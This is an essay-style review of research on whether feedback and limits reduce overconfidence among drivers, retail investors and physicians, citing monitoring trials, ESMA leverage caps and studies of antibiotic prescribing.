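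Recorders had much larger effects in two American studies summarised in NHTSA's *Teen Driver Monitoring Technology* (2018). In the first, 60 newly licensed teenagers were randomly assigned to video feedback, feedback without video or no feedback. Those who got either kind of feedback had 6.1 unsafe events per 1,000 miles, compared with 35.3 for those who got none. Adding video made no clear difference. Parents of everyone who got feedback also received weekly reports, so these studies cannot show the effect of feedback to the teenager alone. The families had also volunteered for a recorder, and may have been unusually willing to act on the reports.

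At work, supervisors can take the place of parents. For *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) put recorders in 315 trucks at 20 sites of two companies and collected data for about two years. Risky driving fell no more among drivers with warning lights in the cab than in a control group that had recorders but no lights. When supervisors also went through video clips with the drivers, the odds of seriously risky driving fell by about half relative to the control group. One company did not assign its sites at random, so this is weaker evidence than the trials with teenagers.

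Some of the apparent improvement in such programmes may come from drivers learning what sets off the recorder. Bell and colleagues explain that drivers can keep using their phones but "drive softer", so that the camera records fewer clips. They also describe an earlier study in which ambulance crews may have fooled the seat-belt sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs. In both cases, a company that judged safety by counting alerts would conclude that driving had become safer.

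### What happens when the feedback stops

The evidence on whether careful driving lasts after feedback stops is mixed. *Age vs. Experience* (McGehee, Reyes and Carney, 2013) gives the full results of the second study in NHTSA's summary, which followed 90 teenagers in Iowa. The researchers provided feedback for 16 weeks, then turned it off for four. Unsafe events became more frequent among drivers aged 14 and 15 who had special licences for getting to school. They did not clearly increase among the 16-year-olds, but the two feedback groups of that age had only about 15 drivers each, so the study could have missed a moderate increase.

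*Using an Event-Triggered Video Intervention System to Expand the Supervised Learning*, an earlier study of 36 suburban teenagers by Carney and McGehee, also found lasting improvement, especially among those who had started with the most unsafe events. However, it had no control group, and new drivers improve with practice anyway. Regression to the mean would also make the worst ones in particular appear to improve.

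Bell and colleagues' truck drivers kept their advantage over the control group after the lights and coaching ended, and the advantage seemed to have grown. However, the cameras stayed in the cabs, so drivers may have suspected that supervisors were still watching. Similarly, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned in a press release carried by Auto123 that teenagers may become less cautious over time if they think their parents have stopped paying attention.

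Yang and colleagues' main result combines three months of active intervention with three months of follow-up, so it does not show whether the effect faded. In Creaser and colleagues' trial, speeding increased in every group over the year, even while the feedback continued, but the group whose parents received reports still sped less than the others. Such feedback has not yet been proven to reduce crashes. Creaser and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of crashes the teenagers reported, but crashes are rare, so 300 drivers may be too few to detect a difference.

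### Phones, rewards and restrictions

Drivers' phone use seems particularly hard to change with information. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* describes a 24-week American trial of the feedback and rewards that insurers use. PropertyCasualty360's *App-based feedback could improve driver habits* (2025) reports that the trial's more than 1,400 participants improved on speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration, but not on handheld phone use. Drivers who text presumably know they are doing it, so they learn little from a weekly report.

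Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, found that feedback comparing drivers with other people did not reduce handheld phone use on its own. Feedback combined with financial incentives reduced it by 38 to 56 seconds per hour of driving. But the treatment groups did not clearly differ from one another, so the trial doesn't prove that the money caused the reduction.

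Creaser and colleagues' system blocked calls and texts while the car was moving. Teenagers called and texted less whether or not their parents received reports. The teenagers didn't have to accept that they were bad at driving while distracted for the block to work.

Another problem with voluntary tools is that few people use them. In Britain, *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) offered new drivers aged 17 to 24 an app that gave feedback on their driving and small rewards such as coffee vouchers. Among those who answered the surveys, the 2,234 people offered the app reported about as many collisions over their first year as the 2,258 who were not. Very few engaged with the app, and the Covid pandemic disrupted the trial, so it is weak evidence about how the app affects regular users.

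People who used the app described their driving as more careless and risky than the control group did. Weekley and colleagues interpret this as a probable loss of safety. It could also mean that the feedback made these drivers more aware of their faults. Without recordings of both groups' driving, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

The same trial offered other new drivers a written agreement with a parent or mentor to avoid situations such as driving at night. Few signed, and collisions did not fall in this group either. Weekley and colleagues say there is much stronger evidence for legal limits, such as a higher minimum age, longer supervised practice and restrictions on the riskiest kinds of driving. These limits apply even to overconfident drivers who would never download an app.

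### Investors and loss warnings

Investors get feedback whenever they lose money, and some respond to it. In *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), Barber, Lee and colleagues studied day traders in Taiwan, who buy and sell the same shares within a day. Unprofitable traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, yet people with a history of losses accounted for 74% of day-trading volume. Because luck affects results, a sensible beginner might keep trading for a while to learn whether they are any good, but Barber and colleagues argue that this kind of learning cannot explain so much trading by people who have lost money.

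In Walters and Fernbach's study, investors traded less after looking up their past returns, but they were trading with money the researchers had given them. Trading less with their own savings months later would be a bigger change in behaviour.

European regulators tried warning investors about other people's losses. From August 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) required brokers selling contracts for difference to state what share of their retail accounts lost money. These contracts let people bet on price changes with far more money than they have deposited. National regulators had found that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money on these contracts.

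Someone can believe such a warning and still ignore it. If 80% of accounts lose money, a trader who thinks he is in the top tenth has no reason to stop. The loss rate across all accounts doesn't correct his mistaken belief about his own rank.

On the same day, ESMA capped clients' bets at between twice their deposit, for cryptocurrencies, and 30 times their deposit, for major currencies. With €1,000 and leverage of 200 to 1, a client controls €200,000, and a fall of 0.5% wipes out the deposit. At 30 to 1, a fall of about 3.3% is needed to wipe it out. The cap therefore reduces losses even if the client stays just as confident. ESMA also banned trading bonuses and stopped clients from losing more than the money in their accounts.

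When ESMA renewed the rules in early 2019, it reported fewer retail accounts and less trading than a year earlier. Brokers had introduced the warning and the limits together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The earlier period also fell within a cryptocurrency boom, so trading might have declined anyway.

An American rule that capped currency traders' leverage in 2010 provides better evidence about limits. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) compared American traders with European traders, who were not subject to the rule. The cap reduced trading volume by 23% and cut the losses of traders who had been using high leverage by 40%. American brokers also had to start disclosing how many of their accounts were profitable. But all their clients could see that disclosure, while the cap mainly constrained the high-leverage traders, so the cap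 probably explains most of the reduction in those traders' losses.

### Doctors who learn what happened to their patients

Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Overconfidence might therefore lead doctors to order too few tests, although the physicians in this study were not treating real patients.

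Telling doctors the right diagnosis does not reliably correct their confidence. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2022), 69 trainee general practitioners diagnosed 12 difficult cases, and half the trainees saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Their confidence matched their accuracy no better overall than the other trainees' did, and matched it less well on the cases they got right. The researchers suggest that seeing their mistakes made these trainees doubt their correct diagnoses too.

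In real hospitals, a memorable case can change which tests doctors order, but perhaps not for long. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) used records of 7,370 American emergency physicians and 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath. Physicians normally tested about 9% of these patients for a blood clot in the lungs. In the ten days after one of a physician's patients was diagnosed with a clot, that physician's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points. Over the following 50 days, the rate was no higher than usual.

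These physicians had seen a clot diagnosed, which is different from learning that they had missed one. Learning of a missed diagnosis might have a stronger effect, but doctors often never find out, because the patient goes to another hospital or recovers. More testing also doesn't prove better judgment, since the result may not change the treatment and extra scans have their own risks.

A bad outcome can make doctors less willing to prescribe a useful drug. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2006) studied doctors who prescribed warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. After one of their patients on warfarin had a major bleed, doctors' odds of prescribing it to later patients fell by 21%. After a patient who was not taking it had a stroke, their prescribing did not clearly change. Doctors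 seem to have been influenced more by harm they might have caused than by harm they might have prevented, and some of their later patients may have gone without warfarin when it would have helped them.

Doctors respond to colleagues' scrutiny as well. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians. Some had to write a justification in the patient's record whenever they prescribed antibiotics for an infection that antibiotics don't treat. Others received regular emails telling them whether they were among the clinicians with the fewest unnecessary prescriptions. Unnecessary prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group with the written justification, and by 5.2 points more with the emails.

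The researchers checked again a year after ending both schemes. Clinicians who had written justifications were now prescribing unnecessary antibiotics about as often as the control group, while those who had received the emails were still prescribing fewer. The emails may have changed what the clinicians saw as normal, though the researchers did not measure whether they became less sure of their own judgment.
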